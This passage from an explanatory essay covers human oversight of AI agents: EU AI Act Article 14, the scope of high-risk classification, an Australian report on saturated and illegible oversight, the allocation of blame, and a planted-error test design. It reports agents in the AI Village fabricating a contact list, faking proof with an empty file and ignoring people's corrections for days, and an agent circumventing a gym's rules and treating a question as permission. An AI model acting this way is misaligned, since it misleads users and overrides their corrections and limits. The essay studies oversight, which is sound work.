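| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | To know that the agent tends to guess when a CV is silent, and to see which criterion it used |
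| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | To remember that a tidy shortlist is easy to accept |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | To know that "no match" means no past night work, not unwillingness |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | To put rejected applicants back on the list |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | To halt it before rejections go out, without leaving applicants in limbo |

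Clause (a) comes closest to covering goal errors. But an agent that competently applies the wrong criterion may produce nothing that looks anomalous, so the recruiter also needs to see how the agent interpreted the request.

Clause (b) is probably the weakest. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the silent defects despite a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

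Clause (d) works for a shortlist but not for a rejection email that an applicant has already read. Clause (e) requires more than a button, because a "safe state" is close to what interruptibility means.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them. The hospital could train the recruiter and give her time to check, but someone shopping at home has no employer to do that.

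### Why many personal agents fall outside it

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents. An agent must therefore meet Article 14 only if it counts as high-risk. It does if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and the pricing of health insurance. It also does if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. An agent sold for buying groceries or booking gym classes meets neither condition.

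General assistants are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, classification depends largely on the purpose the provider describes in its instructions, terms and advertising. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them.

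A company that advertises an assistant for everything, including sorting job applications, might therefore have to meet Article 14 even if most of its customers only use it to order groceries. But the guidelines aren't binding, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft on 12 November. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the guidelines, having a person involved doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class.

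The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

There seems to have been no further change by late November. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 20 November, gives the same dates and notes that they don't depend on when technical standards are ready. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Companies update agents often, so whether the rules cover an existing agent may depend on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

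Some duties already apply to ordinary agents. Since August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people are told when they are dealing with an AI system. This doesn't help users who know they are using an agent but can't tell what it is trying to do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists other laws that bind providers, including those on data protection and product liability. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

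### The Australian report

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* is the most detailed of the official 2026 publications covered here on overseeing agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote it at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, which published it in August. It makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to anything.

It describes two ways oversight fails. Oversight is saturated when agents act faster than people can review, so reviewers tire, trust the output too much and eventually disengage. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. Oversight is illegible when nobody can reconstruct a decision because the reasoning is scattered across several agents.

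Reid and colleagues propose that organisations set a maximum review load for each person. If the queue exceeds that limit, the organisation should slow the system, pause less important agents or add reviewers. They also want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access and roll back its actions, since otherwise people "can approve but cannot meaningfully intervene".

One of their examples shows why that authority matters. In a public experiment called the AI Village, an agent invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The search ended only when a person stepped in.

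The report is about organisations that run several agents, and most of its remedies assume a team of reviewers. It notes that consumers, who have no risk department, can approve their own use of an agent whether or not they have thought about the risk. Consumers can't add reviewers when the queue grows, so the product would have to limit how much reviewing it requires of them.

### Who should carry the blame

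The case for holding users responsible starts with their choice to delegate. They know what they wanted, they benefit when the agent succeeds, and they can keep their bank details to themselves. If somebody else always covered the losses from mistakes, users would also have less reason to state their requests clearly or check the results.

But the person nearest to a failure can take the blame for a system they barely controlled. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied accidents involving automated systems, called this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Shavit and colleagues similarly worry that when several parties could have prevented a harm, each can blame the others, and the blame may land on someone who couldn't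 reasonably have prevented it.

The two sides agree about the easy cases. Operator's user had no chance to refuse the eggs because no prompt appeared. Someone who reads a clear warning, turns off every safeguard and hands over a bank login has accepted much of the risk. The two sides disagree about cases in between, where the product offered some control but few people could have used it well.

If a company can predict that most people will click through an approval prompt, a click on "approve" is poor evidence that a particular customer understood the risk. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The company can still point to a record of the click, so a prompt like that may do more to shift blame to the user than to prevent harm.

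It seems fairest to tie responsibility to the control each party had, including what it could have known. This fits with Shavit and colleagues' argument that accountability should create incentives to reduce harm as efficiently as possible. A deployer can add a payment confirmation once for all customers, whereas without it each customer would have to stay alert on every run. Shavit and colleagues also suggest that responsibility could vary with the setting. If a medical agent gives a wrong diagnosis in a hospital, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor using it, but if the agent is a consumer app, more may fall on the company that sells it.

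This principle doesn't settle every case. Andrew learned of the cancelled gym reservation too late to stop it, but when he asked about moving up the queue, he already knew the agent could get around the gym's rules. He probably bears some responsibility for the cancellation, though less than whoever let the agent treat his question as permission.

### Three questions from 2023

Whether a user had real control is partly a factual question. Shavit and colleagues left open whether reviews should have a minimum length, how to give users enough context, and how to measure whether oversight is meaningful.

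A minimum review time guarantees only that the user waits. Review times are probably more useful as a warning sign. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests checking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or fail to get longer as work becomes more complex. It warns that employers could use such data to judge staff. People who know they are being timed may also simply leave the window open.

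Context could count as enough if it lets most users tell the actions they want from the ones they don't. Hossain and colleagues' comparison of four prompts shows that researchers can test this. No fixed list of details would work for every task, since a user checking a flight needs different facts from a user checking a deleted folder.

The third question is the hardest to answer because a company's ordinary records don't show which errors its users missed, and finding out requires someone to know where the errors are.

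### Testing the user and the agent together

Shavit and colleagues also asked how deployers could evaluate the combination of agent and user. A company that sells a shopping agent could do so by planting goal errors:

1. Participants give the agent tasks of their own. Beforehand, they privately write down what they want and what they would refuse.
2. In a small random share of runs, the researchers make the agent pursue a plausible misreading, such as buying something when the participant wanted a comparison. A simulated checkout protects everyone's money.
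3. Participants get on with other things, as they would at home, and the product shows them only what it normally shows.
4. The researchers record whether the participant steps in, at which step, and whether the agent then stops or accepts the correction.
5. Afterwards, participants review every run at leisure, because the agent will also make mistakes that nobody planted.

When a test forces the agent to misread a request, the agent has no chance to ask a clarifying question. Some runs should therefore use requests that the agent often misreads on its own, so that it can also get credit for asking.

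Suppose the company plants errors in 50 of 1,000 runs, the other 950 turn out to be fine, and the results look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that participants noticed and tried to stop | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Planted errors stopped before the payment | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| Harmless runs that participants stopped | 38 of 950 | 4% |

Users detected 60% of the errors but prevented only 40% of the purchases, because in ten cases they stepped in too late or the agent carried on. Tests therefore need to measure the time to stop both in seconds and relative to the first irreversible action. With only 50 planted errors, the true prevention rate could plausibly be between 28% and 54%.

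Narrowing that range to about five percentage points either way would take nearly 400 planted errors, or almost 8,000 runs if only one in 20 contains an error. A large company could run a study of that size, while a small one could reduce the number of runs by planting errors more often. But its participants would soon learn to expect errors, so the study would overstate how often users notice them.

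Two comparisons would make the figures more useful. Running the same tasks with nobody watching would show what the agent and its monitor prevent by themselves, and so how much the user adds. Reid and colleagues suggest the second, which is to compare what reviewers catch under a normal workload with what they catch when they have plenty of time. If reviewers do well only with plenty of time, the product gives them too much to review. If they do badly even then, it probably isn't showing them the information they need.

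### Whether anyone has to run such a test

No rule or standard covered here requires this test. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but it doesn't set a detection rate or prescribe an experiment. A provider could try to comply by pointing to its displays, instructions and stop button, without showing that anyone has caught an error with them.

Technical standards could eventually fill the gap. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the first harmonised standard under the Act covers quality management under Article 17. Companies that follow it are presumed to comply with that article, but not with the human oversight requirements. The European Commission also plans guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements. The guidelines could name planted-error tests as evidence that oversight is effective.

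Reid and colleagues recommend planting known failures among the items that reviewers approve and measuring how many they catch, but organisations are free to ignore this advice. A binding version under Article 14 would still not cover agents sold only for shopping or booking classes. For those agents, testing would depend on whether the deployer is willing to find out, and perhaps publish, how often its customers miss a mistake.
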